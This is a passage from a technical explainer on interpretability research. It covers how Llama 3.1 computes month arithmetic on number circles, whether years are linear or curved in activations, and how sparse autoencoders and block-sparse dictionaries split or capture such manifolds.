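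To find where the addition happens, the researchers trained small subspaces so that copying a subspace's contents from another prompt would change the answer as if only the month, or only the number to add, had changed. At the prompt's last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the month this way worked 93% of the time and swapping the number worked 98% of the time. Just after this MLP, swapping the month rarely worked, but an eight-dimensional subspace now carried the answer, so the MLP had combined the month and the number.

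The month circle was not at that token when this happened. A probe could find the circle at the token for "August" throughout the network, but it could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

The most direct evidence comes from moving Llama's layer-18 activations from month questions into an ordinary addition prompt. With the activations for "six months after August", Llama tended to print 14, or sometimes 114. Over all month questions, it printed the expected total, or that total plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never printed a month. Totals of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both mean September. The extra 100 may appear because totals in month questions never reach the hundreds, so that digit doesn't need to be represented.

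The transfer also works in reverse. Activations from "6+8=" make Llama answer a month question with "February", and these transfers succeed about as often as Llama answers month questions correctly on its own. The researchers trained the subspaces for months and addition separately, so the transfer is hard to attribute to that training.

### Eight plus six, circle by circle

Llama computes this sum on the circles it uses for ordinary numbers. On a circle of period $T$, the number $n$ is $360n/T$ degrees from zero. The table shows the sum worked out with ideal angles. Its last column lists the totals that match the resulting angle on each circle, up to 36, the largest total in the researchers' main set of month questions.

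| Period | August (8) | Six | Total | Numbers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | all even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, 34 |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 14, 34 |
| 50 | 57.6° | 43.2° | 100.8° | 14 |

The circle of period 50 would be enough on its own if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers are only 7.2 degrees apart on it. They are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2, so circles with short periods make the answer precise, as in the code with two circles. When the researchers switched off two neurons that distinguish odd totals from even ones, Llama gave more probability to the months on either side of the correct one.

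Adding angles on the month circle would have given the same answer. Each month is 30 degrees, so August is at 240 degrees and six months add 180. The total of 420 degrees is one full turn plus 60, which is February. The number 14 would never appear, because 14 and 2 are the same point on this circle. Llama's tendency to print 14 is therefore strong evidence that it doesn't compute the answer this way.

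Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP. The neurons fall into groups, and each group writes to a circle with a different period. On a given circle, the neurons' contributions add up to a vector that points roughly at the correct total, like the population vector for a monkey's reach. Each neuron multiplies two values together. In most of the neurons, one value responds mainly to the starting month or hour and the other to the number being added. This arrangement suits a rotation because the trigonometric identity for adding angles is made of such products.

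Switching off these 28 neurons reduced accuracy on month questions that add up to 12 months from 81% to 37%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead reduced it only to 78%. On ordinary addition, accuracy fell from 95% to 24% without the 28 neurons and to 86% without the others.

A list of neurons is therefore short here, but it is informative only if the neurons are labeled correctly. One neuron in the period-10 group responds similarly to seven months after June, seven hours after 06:00 and seventeen hours after 16:00. An interpreter who looked only at questions about months might label it "June" and miss that it tracks last digits.

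### What the month circle is for

Feucht and colleagues' result is consistent with the earlier interventions but changes how to interpret them. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circle at the token that names the day or month, where Llama 3.1 also has one. Their experiment shows that this circle can determine which month later layers use. Those layers can then look up the month's number and add on other circles. So even if a model has a circle of months, and moving it changes the answer correctly, the model may not add by going round that circle, and Llama 3.1 doesn't. Nobody has shown that Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B takes the same route as Llama 3.1.

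The evidence that Llama's number circles carry the total by themselves is less complete. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the circles on ordinary sums, then used them in month questions to set every circle to a chosen total. On average, this moved Llama's answer to the matching month, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural radius. Even then, the method largely failed for "three months after January". Goodfire presents this steering as proof that the model computes with the circles, but acknowledges in a footnote to the same post that the unnatural magnitude leaves the account incomplete.

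The change probably had to be so large because other parts of the activation also carry the total and outweigh a natural-sized change to the circles, or because the probes point slightly away from the directions the model uses. The swaps between tasks used natural magnitudes, but they also changed more dimensions than the circles occupy. They are therefore stronger evidence that Llama computes 14 on the way to February than that it uses only these circles.

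*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, a follow-up study, supports the same conclusion. It used month questions with totals up to 96, of which Llama answered 36.3% correctly. The researchers trained a small set of extra weights to bring the circles for the month and the added number closer to perfect circles at layer 18, without training on the answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly more than the 71.9% from ordinary training on the answers. But when they copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Copying the 16 most-changed directions recovered most of the gain. Training on the circles had evidently improved something outside them that is also necessary for correct answers.

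The results for weekdays are less consistent than those for months. The transfers to addition fit best if Monday was 5, while the steering worked best if Saturday was 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how Llama numbers the days, but switching off the 28 neurons did cut accuracy on weekday questions from 92% to 41%. They also did not work out how Llama turns 14 into February, a step that seems to cause many of its errors. When Llama gave the wrong month, moving its activations into an addition prompt still produced the correct total 63% of the time.

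### Years and other quantities that look straight

Some quantities seem to need no circle. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted linear probes to Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted dates, or latitude and longitude, from the activations at the last token of a name, and their success became standard evidence that models represent time and space along straight directions. According to Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, other researchers found a nearly linear representation of numerical facts about people, such as the year of Karl Popper's birth, and could make a model give a higher or lower number by raising or lowering particular activations.

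These results are equally consistent with a gently curved representation, as the linear probe for Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count showed. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century also lie along a curve.

Tiblias and colleagues compared such shapes directly. They specified the distances between points on a line, a semicircle, a circle or in a set of separate clusters, found the linear projection of the activations that best matched each, and measured the error on new data. In three small language models, dates fitted a circle best when the question was who had done something first, but the same kind of dates fitted clusters best when the question was who had been born in a particular season. For historical events between 1900 and 2000, a semicircle fitted one model better than a line did. The researchers warn that competing shapes often score almost equally well, as we would expect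 for a semicircle and a line, because a semicircle contains such a good approximation to a line.

They also found that adding noise to the subspace for a shape made the models reason worse, while adding the same noise to random subspaces made little difference. As with the similar test on Haiku, this shows only that the models use the subspace. Some curves may have no effect on the output. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which the numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U shape that the model did not use.

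Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, offers a better test of whether years are straight. An ordinary probe tries to predict the year $z$ from the activation $\mathbf{x}$. Modell's probe also chooses which function of the year to predict, by minimising

$$E\Big[\big(f(z)-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}-b\big)^2\Big]$$

over the function $f$, the direction $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a penalty keeps it smooth. Once the probe has found the most predictable function, it looks for the next one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If a model placed years on a straight line, every direction in activation space would give a linear function of the year, and the search would find nothing after the first function.

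Modell ran the probe on Llama 2 7B with the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The function of the year that the activations predicted best was very close to the year itself, as linear probes had suggested. The activations also predicted further, curved functions of the year on new titles. When Modell rotated the first five functions to make each as concentrated as possible, they roughly separated the decades. The activations accounted for 34 to 44% of the variance in these rotated functions. The linear probes had therefore found one coordinate of a curve whose other coordinates help distinguish the decades.

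Some of the curve's extra coordinates could also come from separate features for styles and subjects that were popular at different times. Modell's method assumes that the release year is independent of everything else the activations represent, which is unlikely for popular culture. A direction for disco, for example, would help predict a function that peaks in the late 1970s, even if the model represented the year itself on a line.

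Modell also tested whether the curve affects the model's answers. Adding the vector for a target year to the activation at the end of a title made Llama more likely to give a release date within two years of the target. The effect was greatest at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on when the work came out. It fell sharply after layer 15 and had disappeared by layer 20. The curve Modell plots in most detail is from layer 16, just after the layers where changing it has the most effect.

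As with the number circles, the change was far larger than natural, since by the paper's definitions Modell added 100 times the average displacement associated with a year. Modell also did not compare the curve with a straight line fitted to the same activations. The experiment is evidence that Llama reads release dates from these directions, but it does not show whether the curve's bends affect the answer.

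## What a sparse autoencoder does with a curve

Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find many of the circles and curves in language models. A sparse autoencoder can only add up atoms that each point in one fixed direction, but these sums can still reproduce a curve, with either a few broad atoms or many narrow ones. Which of these it learns depends on how its training limits or penalises active atoms and on the network it is trained on.

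### A circle worked by hand

Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and suppose that only one atom may be active at a time. For a point at an angle $\delta$ from the nearest atom, the best strength for that atom is $\cos\delta$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\delta$. With $N$ evenly spaced atoms, the worst-placed points are $\pi/N$ from an atom. Keeping the squared error below 0.01 everywhere therefore requires

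$$\sin^2\frac{\pi}{N} < 0.01, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N > \frac{\pi}{\arcsin 0.1} \approx 31.4.$$

It takes 32 atoms, each covering about 11 degrees.

If two atoms may be active, three atoms at 120 degrees to one another rebuild every point exactly. A point at an angle $\theta$ from the first atom, on the way to the second, is

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\sin(120^\circ-\theta)}{\sin 120^\circ}\,\mathbf{d}_1 + \frac{\sin\theta}{\sin 120^\circ}\,\mathbf{d}_2,$$

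and neither strength is negative. The network has not changed, but a reader of the dictionary would now see three broad features instead of 32 narrow ones.

An L1 penalty grows with the total strength of the active atoms but doesn't limit their number. If two neighbouring atoms reconstruct each point exactly, their combined strength averages $\tan(\pi/N)/(\pi/N)$ around the circle.

| Atoms on the circle | Average total strength |
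|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.006 |

The total cannot fall below 1, because atoms of length 1 with a smaller total cannot reach a point at distance 1 from the origin. Adding atoms always reduces the penalty, but by less and less.

These figures assume the best possible strengths, which a trained autoencoder may be unable to compute. Its encoder applies a ReLU to a single weighted sum, so each atom's tuning curve on a circle is a cosine with the bottom cut off. Four atoms at right angles can reconstruct the circle exactly with such curves. The three-atom solution is impossible with them because it requires each atom to be more active 30 degrees to either side of its own direction (1.15) than along it (1).

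### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues give names to the possible outcomes. An autoencoder captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of atoms $S$ rebuilds every point on it:

$$\Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i\in S} z_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } \mathbf{x} \text{ on the manifold},$$

where $z_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of atom $i$. The group may contain at most $k$ atoms, where $k$ is the manifold's embedding dimension. In shattering, the extreme form of tiling, different stretches of the manifold activate almost entirely different atoms, as in the 32-atom circle. In dilution, the sets of active atoms overlap heavily, but no group of $k$ atoms accounts for the whole manifold.

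The limit of $k$ atoms is strict. A circle has an embedding dimension of two, but two atoms with non-negative strengths can reach only the wedge between them. An autoencoder can represent the whole circle by adding a fixed offset that moves it into the wedge, but it then adds the same offset to inputs unrelated to the circle. Without an offset, even the four-atom solution exceeds the limit, although it hardly fragments the circle.

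Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. The manifold must lie in a flat space of $k$ dimensions, exactly $k$ of the dictionary's atoms must span that space, and no two atoms in the whole dictionary may point in similar or opposite directions:

$$|\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j| \le \mu < \frac{1}{2k-1} \quad\text{for all } i \ne j.$$

If the autoencoder then reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most $\lambda$, an idealised decoder with the same dictionary captures the manifold with an error proportional to $\lambda$. The idealised decoder replaces the trained encoder with a search that repeatedly picks the atom closest to the part of the point not yet reconstructed, and it can use negative strengths. The reasoning is that no combination of such distinct atoms can cancel a large strength on an atom outside the group, so that strength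 would cause reconstruction error.

The condition on $\mu$ limits how many atoms can lie in the manifold's space. For a circle, $\mu$ must be below 1/3, so any two atoms must lie along lines more than 70 degrees apart. Three lines in a plane cannot all be more than 60 degrees apart, so the circle's plane has room for only two atoms. Similarly, a $k$-dimensional space has room for only $k$ atoms, because any $k+1$ directions in it include two whose overlap is at least $1/k$. The theorem therefore assumes a dictionary with no spare atoms in the manifold's space. It shows that such a dictionary can be used well, but does not establish whether training will produce one.

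### A test with known shapes

To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial data from 48 manifolds, six variants each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They scaled the manifolds to the same average size and placed each in a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Each example was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise.

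The researchers trained TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms on two million examples. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest atoms on each input and sets the rest to zero; here that number ranged from 3 to 25. To measure capture, the researchers picked the few atoms whose directions best explained one manifold's contribution, set all the others to zero, and checked how much of that contribution the chosen atoms rebuilt.

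The autoencoders shattered the manifolds at the lowest budgets, captured them at intermediate ones and diluted them at the highest. Goodfire describes dilution as conceptually between shattering and capture, which is true of how far neighbouring points share atoms but not of the order in which the three appeared as the budget grew in this experiment.

Bhalla and colleagues report that capture peaks at a budget of about four active atoms. This is puzzling because the manifolds have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so capturing four manifolds at once should take about ten atoms. The patterns of which atoms fire together separated the manifolds most cleanly at budgets of about 8 to 16, which fits this estimate better.

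### Years, weekdays and temperatures in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. One used the L1 penalty and another used TopK. A third, JumpReLU, learns a separate firing threshold for each atom. BatchTopK limits the total number of active atoms across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more atoms than others, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and the researchers analysed only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the activations' variance.

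On average, these autoencoders did not capture the manifolds compactly. When the researchers rebuilt a manifold from a growing number of selected atoms, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of atoms passed the manifold's embedding dimension, then levelled off. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds. The result is an average over manifolds and types of autoencoder, so it does not show which quantities are captured least compactly.

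To represent years, for example, most of the autoencoders learned some atoms that fire on a particular final digit, and so once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. Together these can identify a year, much as a short circle and a long one can identify a number. But an atom for years ending in 7 responds to ten separate years in a century, so it is not simply a tile on the curve. A researcher who plotted it only from 1990 to 1999 would see a single narrow peak and could easily mistake it for a detector of 1997.

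The type of autoencoder also affects where the boundaries between atoms fall. The researchers sampled points from the space around the weekday curve and recorded which atom was strongest at each one. For the same model activations, TopK autoencoders divided the space by angle, into wedges, while autoencoders with an L1 penalty divided it along straight boundaries.

In Goodfire's example from the temperature curve, an atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and an atom for extreme heat fires at the other. This pair alone would be poor evidence of tiling. Because an atom's strength cannot be negative, an autoencoder needs two atoms even for a straight line that extends both ways from its average, and those atoms would probably get the same two labels.

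The months in Mistral 7B are a clearer case of dilution. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found 77 atoms in an existing autoencoder for the model that respond selectively to month names. Twelve of these atoms each make the largest contribution on some part of the circle of months. Together, those 12 supply only 28% of the group's activity on month names, so someone who kept only them would discard most of that activity.

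### Finding the atoms that belong together

When many atoms share a manifold, researchers have to work out which ones to group. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms that point in similar directions. This method can fail because the atoms that capture a plane may be perpendicular to each other, and atoms on distant stretches of a curve may point in very different directions.

Bhalla and colleagues look at when atoms fire. They set $s_i$ to 1 if atom $i$ is active and −1 if it is not, then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

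$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i\,s_i\Big)$$

$h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures whether atoms $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together or avoid each other, after controlling for the other atoms. Capture should give positive couplings, shattering negative ones, and dilution a mixture. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that two atoms belong to the same manifold, so the method groups atoms by the magnitude of their couplings.

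The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine atoms, the top three for each of colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three groups cleanly, while similarity of direction and correlation between strengths did not. However, a much simpler measure, how often one atom fires when another does, worked about as well. The test supports grouping atoms by when they fire, but it does not show that the Ising model is needed to do so.

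Detecting that two atoms fire together less often than chance takes a lot of data. In a dictionary of 32,768 atoms with 64 active at a time, an average atom fires on one token in 512. Two unrelated atoms would fire together on only about one token in 262,000, so finding no such tokens is weak evidence until the sample contains millions of tokens. Neighbouring atoms with overlapping tuning curves are much easier to link, which may be why the simpler measure did so well.

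Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising method to a whole dictionary and recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which they had already studied. They also found a group they had not been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They regard such grouping as a workaround, because atoms with mixed roles blur the boundaries between groups.

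### How many atoms one quantity can absorb

Splitting a manifold among many atoms is unavoidable if too few may be active at once. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a lower bound for a feature that lies at distance $t$ from the origin in a $d$-dimensional space. If at most $k$ atoms may be active, with $k<d$, then rebuilding every point to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes at least

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

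atoms, where $C$ does not depend on the error. For a circle with one active atom the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the number of atoms, as in the calculation by hand. With one active atom the exponent is $d-1$, and the bound grows exponentially with dimension. The table shows what happens to a six-dimensional feature when the permitted error becomes ten times smaller.

| Atoms allowed to be active | Minimum number of atoms grows by a factor of |
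|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1 (six atoms suffice for any error) |

This growth usually doesn't apply to a single quantity, because the proof assumes that the feature fills a patch of the sphere in all $d$ dimensions, and a curve does not. The curve for Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count spans six dimensions, but one number specifies a position on it. With one atom active at a time, the number of atoms needed to represent the count grows only in proportion to the curve's length divided by the error.

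Dalili and Mahdavi also trained TopK autoencoders on artificial activations, each the sum of four features with 1 to 16 dimensions. With a limit of 64 active atoms, the autoencoders used about two atoms per dimension: 2.0 for one-dimensional features, 8.1 for four-dimensional ones and 31.8 for sixteen-dimensional ones. Halving the limit barely changed the count for four-dimensional features, at 8.0, but raised the count for sixteen-dimensional ones to 646.8. The variance explained in the sixteen-dimensional features fell from 92.6% to 47.1%, so the extra atoms reflected failing reconstruction rather than a finer tracing of the features.

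With an L1 penalty, splitting can lower the loss even when a few atoms would be enough. Suppose an autoencoder has one atom along each axis of a feature's space. The penalty makes the strength of every active atom slightly too small, which leaves a small error along each axis. A new diagonal atom points along several of these errors at once, so using it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any off-axis atom in the feature's space lowers the expected loss if the strengths are optimal. They do not extend this result to TopK.

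Michaud and colleagues ask when this incentive would use up a dictionary. They treat training as the allocation of a fixed number of atoms among features. If feature $i$ occurs in a share $p_i$ of inputs and receives $n_i$ atoms, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i).$$

For a feature that is either present or absent, only the first atom reduces the loss $L_i$. Additional atoms can keep reducing the loss on a manifold, so another atom on a common manifold may reduce the total loss more than a first atom for a rare feature.

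In the model, the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of dictionary elements assigned to it. If every feature is such a manifold and $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the size of the dictionary. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features.

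In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold of this kind and all the others were either present or absent. A dictionary of 100 million atoms captured only three million features and used the rest of its atoms on the manifold. A $\beta$ of 0.05 reproduces that figure. The last atom on the manifold then lowers the loss by about $2\times10^{-10}$ in the model's units, the same reduction that a first atom gives for roughly the three-millionth feature.

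A $\beta$ that small is realistic only for manifolds with many intrinsic dimensions. Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. On a circle, the formula for average total strength implies that the saving from one more atom shrinks as $1/N^3$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and ideal strengths, a circle would get only about 90 atoms even if it were a million times as common as the rarest feature in the dictionary. That many atoms for one quantity would be inconvenient to interpret, but they would not use up a dictionary of millions.

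The encoder probably explains why tiling stopped at about two atoms per dimension when points varied in their distance from the centre. The encoder needs a threshold to confine an atom to a narrow stretch of the circle, but a fixed threshold gives a wide stretch when the feature is intense and a narrow one when it is faint. Without a threshold, every atom responds to half the circle, and two atoms per dimension are enough. TopK autoencoders do not have this limitation, because they keep only the most active atoms, and which atoms those are can depend on angle alone. Michaud and colleagues found the early stop with ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, so it may not apply to a TopK autoencoder with too small a budget.

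Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders waste atoms in this way. In two autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2, they measured how quickly firing frequency falls from the most common atoms to rarer ones, and found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They take these to suggest an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative and the scaling harmless. How often atoms fire may also be a poor guide to how often features occur. They also found that few atoms in the Gemma autoencoders pointed in nearly the same direction as a neighbour. In the autoencoder they examined more closely, the nearest neighbour of each such atom never fired. If the autoencoders finely tiled common manifolds, there should have been many close pairs of active atoms.

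### Tiling without a sparsity penalty

Tiling can also be the best solution to a problem that involves neither reconstruction nor a sparsity penalty. Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2019), in *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms*, review networks that learn by comparing pairs of inputs. The basic objective makes the dot product of two outputs match that of the two inputs:

$$\min \sum_{t,t'} \big(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{x}_{t'} - \mathbf{y}_t\cdot\mathbf{y}_{t'}\big)^2$$

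If outputs may be negative, the best solution keeps the main principal components. For a circle these are two coordinates, which corresponds to capture.

The solution changes when outputs cannot be negative and only sufficiently similar inputs should have similar outputs. *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019) describes such an objective, which pushes the dot product of the outputs for dissimilar inputs towards zero. Because the outputs are non-negative, their dot product is zero only if no unit is active for both inputs, so distant parts of the manifold have to use different units. Pehlevan and Chklovskii report that the best tuning curves on a circle are cosines with the bottom cut off, the same shape that an autoencoder's encoder produces. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) tested a more recent version of the method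 and again found units that each respond to a small stretch of a ring.

Brains and many artificial networks also have units whose activity cannot be negative, which may lead them to tile a quantity. The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a likely example. Tiling in a dictionary therefore does not by itself show that the autoencoder split something the network had represented as a whole. A researcher would have to check whether the network's own units have similar tuning curves.

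### Why Haiku's ten features did not multiply

In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues report that larger dictionaries did not divide the curve for Haiku's character count more finely. A larger dictionary should do so if dictionaries could divide a curve in any number of ways. Instead, dictionaries of different sizes learned features with very similar tuning curves, including the gradual widening at higher counts, and the features' directions were arranged in similar ways. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this way of dividing the curve is "in some sense canonical" and that Michaud and colleagues' concern does not apply here.

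The count is a demanding test of that concern because it is active on so many tokens. In the allocation model, common manifolds absorb the most atoms, yet only ten atoms in a dictionary of 10 million had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. The selection criteria weaken this evidence somewhat, since they could easily have excluded atoms that combined the count with something else.

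Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of a line of text fixes the positions of the features. The first feature sits there, the next has to begin where the first fades, and so on. An evenly sampled circle has no start, so nothing determines where the features go. If this is right, feature positions should vary more between dictionaries for weekdays and months, which have no natural starting point, than for counts and ages.

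The larger dictionaries may also have used their extra atoms for a different variable, the line's width. Haiku has three features for counts of about 20 to 45 characters, and line width distinguishes them. A researcher who looked only at the character count would see three overlapping atoms on one stretch of the curve and could reasonably call this dilution. Some of the redundancy in Llama may likewise come from variables that Bhalla and colleagues did not vary in their sentences.

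These points make the results easier to reconcile. Extra atoms on a one-dimensional curve bring quickly diminishing returns, so a larger dictionary can use them for rarer features or for variables that interact with the count. The large numbers come from features with many dimensions, budgets that are too small, or a very slow fall in the loss. Gurnee and colleagues also changed the size of one kind of dictionary, while Bhalla and colleagues compared different kinds. Nobody has yet trained one type of autoencoder at many sizes and budgets on the same layer and counted the atoms on each known curve, which would settle the matter.

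### Unstable dictionaries, weak steering and misleading labels

Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling explains several known problems with sparse autoencoders. One is that autoencoders trained on the same activations often learn different atoms. This is unsurprising on a circle, where the atoms' positions are arbitrary.

Of these problems, they tested only this one. They paired the atoms of different autoencoders using optimal transport, which minimizes the total mismatch between pairs. The atoms' directions matched poorly, and their activity on random data matched only slightly better, but their activity on points from a particular manifold matched well. Individual atoms differed between autoencoders, but the relationships they captured between positions on the manifold were largely similar.

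The test compared types of autoencoder, so it does not directly show that repeated runs of one type differ for the same reason. The poor match on random data also covers every atom in the dictionary, most of which nobody has linked to a curve. If tiling causes much of the instability, atoms on known curves should vary more between runs than atoms for features that are simply present or absent.

The second problem is that turning up a single atom often has a weak or erratic effect on the model. The geometry makes this plausible. If the activation is at 30 degrees on a circle of radius 1, adding an atom that points to 90 degrees at a strength of 1 moves it only to 60 degrees and pushes it off the circle, to 1.73 from the centre. In their steering experiments, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between the averages for different values, and did not try this with real atoms.

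They did not test their explanation for misleading labels either. They argue that an atom on one stretch of a manifold can be interpreted only together with the others, so a label based on that atom alone will miss the quantity. This would explain why the automatic labels of the counting features barely mention counting, and why none of the 23 atoms on Goodfire's rhyme surface has a label about rhyme. But a label can also be wrong for an atom that isn't on a curve, because the labelling model was given only that atom's strongest examples. Comparing how accurate labels are for atoms on known curves and for other atoms would help separate the two causes.

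## Dictionaries whose units are groups of directions

Researchers can group an autoencoder's atoms after training to reassemble curves that the dictionary has split among them. They can instead train a dictionary whose entries are small subspaces from the start, so that a single entry with two coordinates can represent a ring of weekdays. Only a few entries are still active at a time, but each has a position as well as a strength.

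### Counting groups instead of atoms

Divide a dictionary into $G$ blocks of $b$ directions each. If $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$ and $\mathbf{z}_g$ is the list of $b$ strengths that go with them, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \mathbf{z}_g D_g,$$

with $\mathbf{z}_g$ exactly zero for most blocks. This is the additive mixture of manifolds, with a flat $b$-dimensional space around each manifold. Fel and colleagues point out that fitting it involves two separate problems, finding which manifolds are present and finding where the activation lies on each. Only the first calls for sparsity. They therefore limit the number of active blocks and leave the strengths inside an active block free.

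The size of a block's activity is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared strengths. For a circle of radius 1 and a block of two perpendicular directions, the norm is 1 at every angle. A penalty on the norm is therefore constant around the circle and, unlike an L1 penalty, does not reward the autoencoder for adding atoms between the two directions.

The norm also makes the choice of axes irrelevant. If $Q$ is any rotation of the block's coordinates, then

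$$\mathbf{z}_g D_g = (\mathbf{z}_g Q^\top)(Q D_g),$$

so rotating the strengths and the directions together changes neither the reconstruction nor the norm. The entry is the subspace itself, and no direction inside it has a special status.

Fel and colleagues also derive this kind of sparsity from a probability model. Suppose each block is on with probability $\pi$, its strengths are then equally likely to be anywhere in a ball $B_R$ of radius $R$, and the activation contains Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For a known dictionary, the most probable strengths minimise

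$$\tfrac12\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\times(\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2\log\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(B_R)\right).$$

The ball's volume is proportional to $R^b$, so when $R$ is large, activating a block with more dimensions adds a larger penalty, which better reconstruction must offset. Finding the exact minimum is intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it.

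Group sparsity is much older than interpretability research. Statisticians introduced the group lasso in 2006 to select regression variables in predefined groups. Hyvärinen and Hoyer had applied a related method, independent subspace analysis, to natural images in 2000. The norm of an image's projection onto each learned subspace behaves like the response of a complex cell in the visual cortex, which signals that an edge is present but not its exact position. Interpreting a continuous quantity also requires the position within the subspace, which the norm discards.

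### Three block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues built three versions, which they call block-sparse featurizers. They differ in how they compute the strengths:

$$\mathbf{z} = \begin{cases}\Pi_k(\mathbf{x}W+\mathbf{b}) & \text{vanilla}\\[2pt] \Pi_k(\gamma\,\mathbf{x}D^\top) & \text{Grassmannian}\\[2pt] \mathrm{sh}_\theta(\mathbf{x}W+\mathbf{b}) & \text{group lasso}\end{cases}$$

The operation $\Pi_k$ keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms and sets the rest to zero. The vanilla version learns its encoder $W$ and its dictionary $D$ separately. The Grassmannian version uses the dictionary for both jobs, keeps the directions within each block perpendicular and of length 1, and learns one number $\gamma$ to correct the scale. The group lasso version adds the sum of the norms to the training loss and shrinks every block by

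$$\mathrm{sh}_\theta(\mathbf{z})_g = \max\!\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\lVert\mathbf{z}_g\rVert},\,0\right)\mathbf{z}_g.$$

With $\theta=1$, a block with strengths 3 and 4 has a norm of 5 and shrinks to 2.4 and 3.2, without changing direction. Subtracting 1 from each strength separately would give 2 and 3, and would change the direction by about three degrees.

None of the three applies a ReLU to the strengths, so a block of two directions can represent every point on a circle centred on the origin.

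The lack of negative strengths probably explains part of an earlier failure. Soon after a team discovered the weekday and month circles in GPT-2 and Mistral, one of its members and two collaborators spent about three months on autoencoders with groups of two atoms. On artificial data made from 1,600 circles, each group at first learned two copies of one direction. A penalty on overlap within groups fixed this, but several groups still shared each circle, because two atoms without negative strengths cannot cover a circle. In GPT-2, the grouped autoencoder still used many atoms to span the weekday and month planes. It revealed little interesting structure that clustering an ordinary autoencoder's atoms might not also have found.

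### Recovering known factors

Fel and colleagues tested their versions on artificial activations in 128 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of four factors drawn from a set of 128. Half the factors in the set were line segments, and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. For each factor, they found the block whose firing best predicted the factor's presence and measured how much of the factor's variance that block alone reconstructed.

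| Method | As published | After changes by Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 | |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.53 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Ceiling, with the true subspaces known | 0.99 | |

The TopK autoencoder could use negative strengths, and the researchers gave it as many atoms for each factor as that factor had dimensions. Its low score therefore comes from the lack of grouping.

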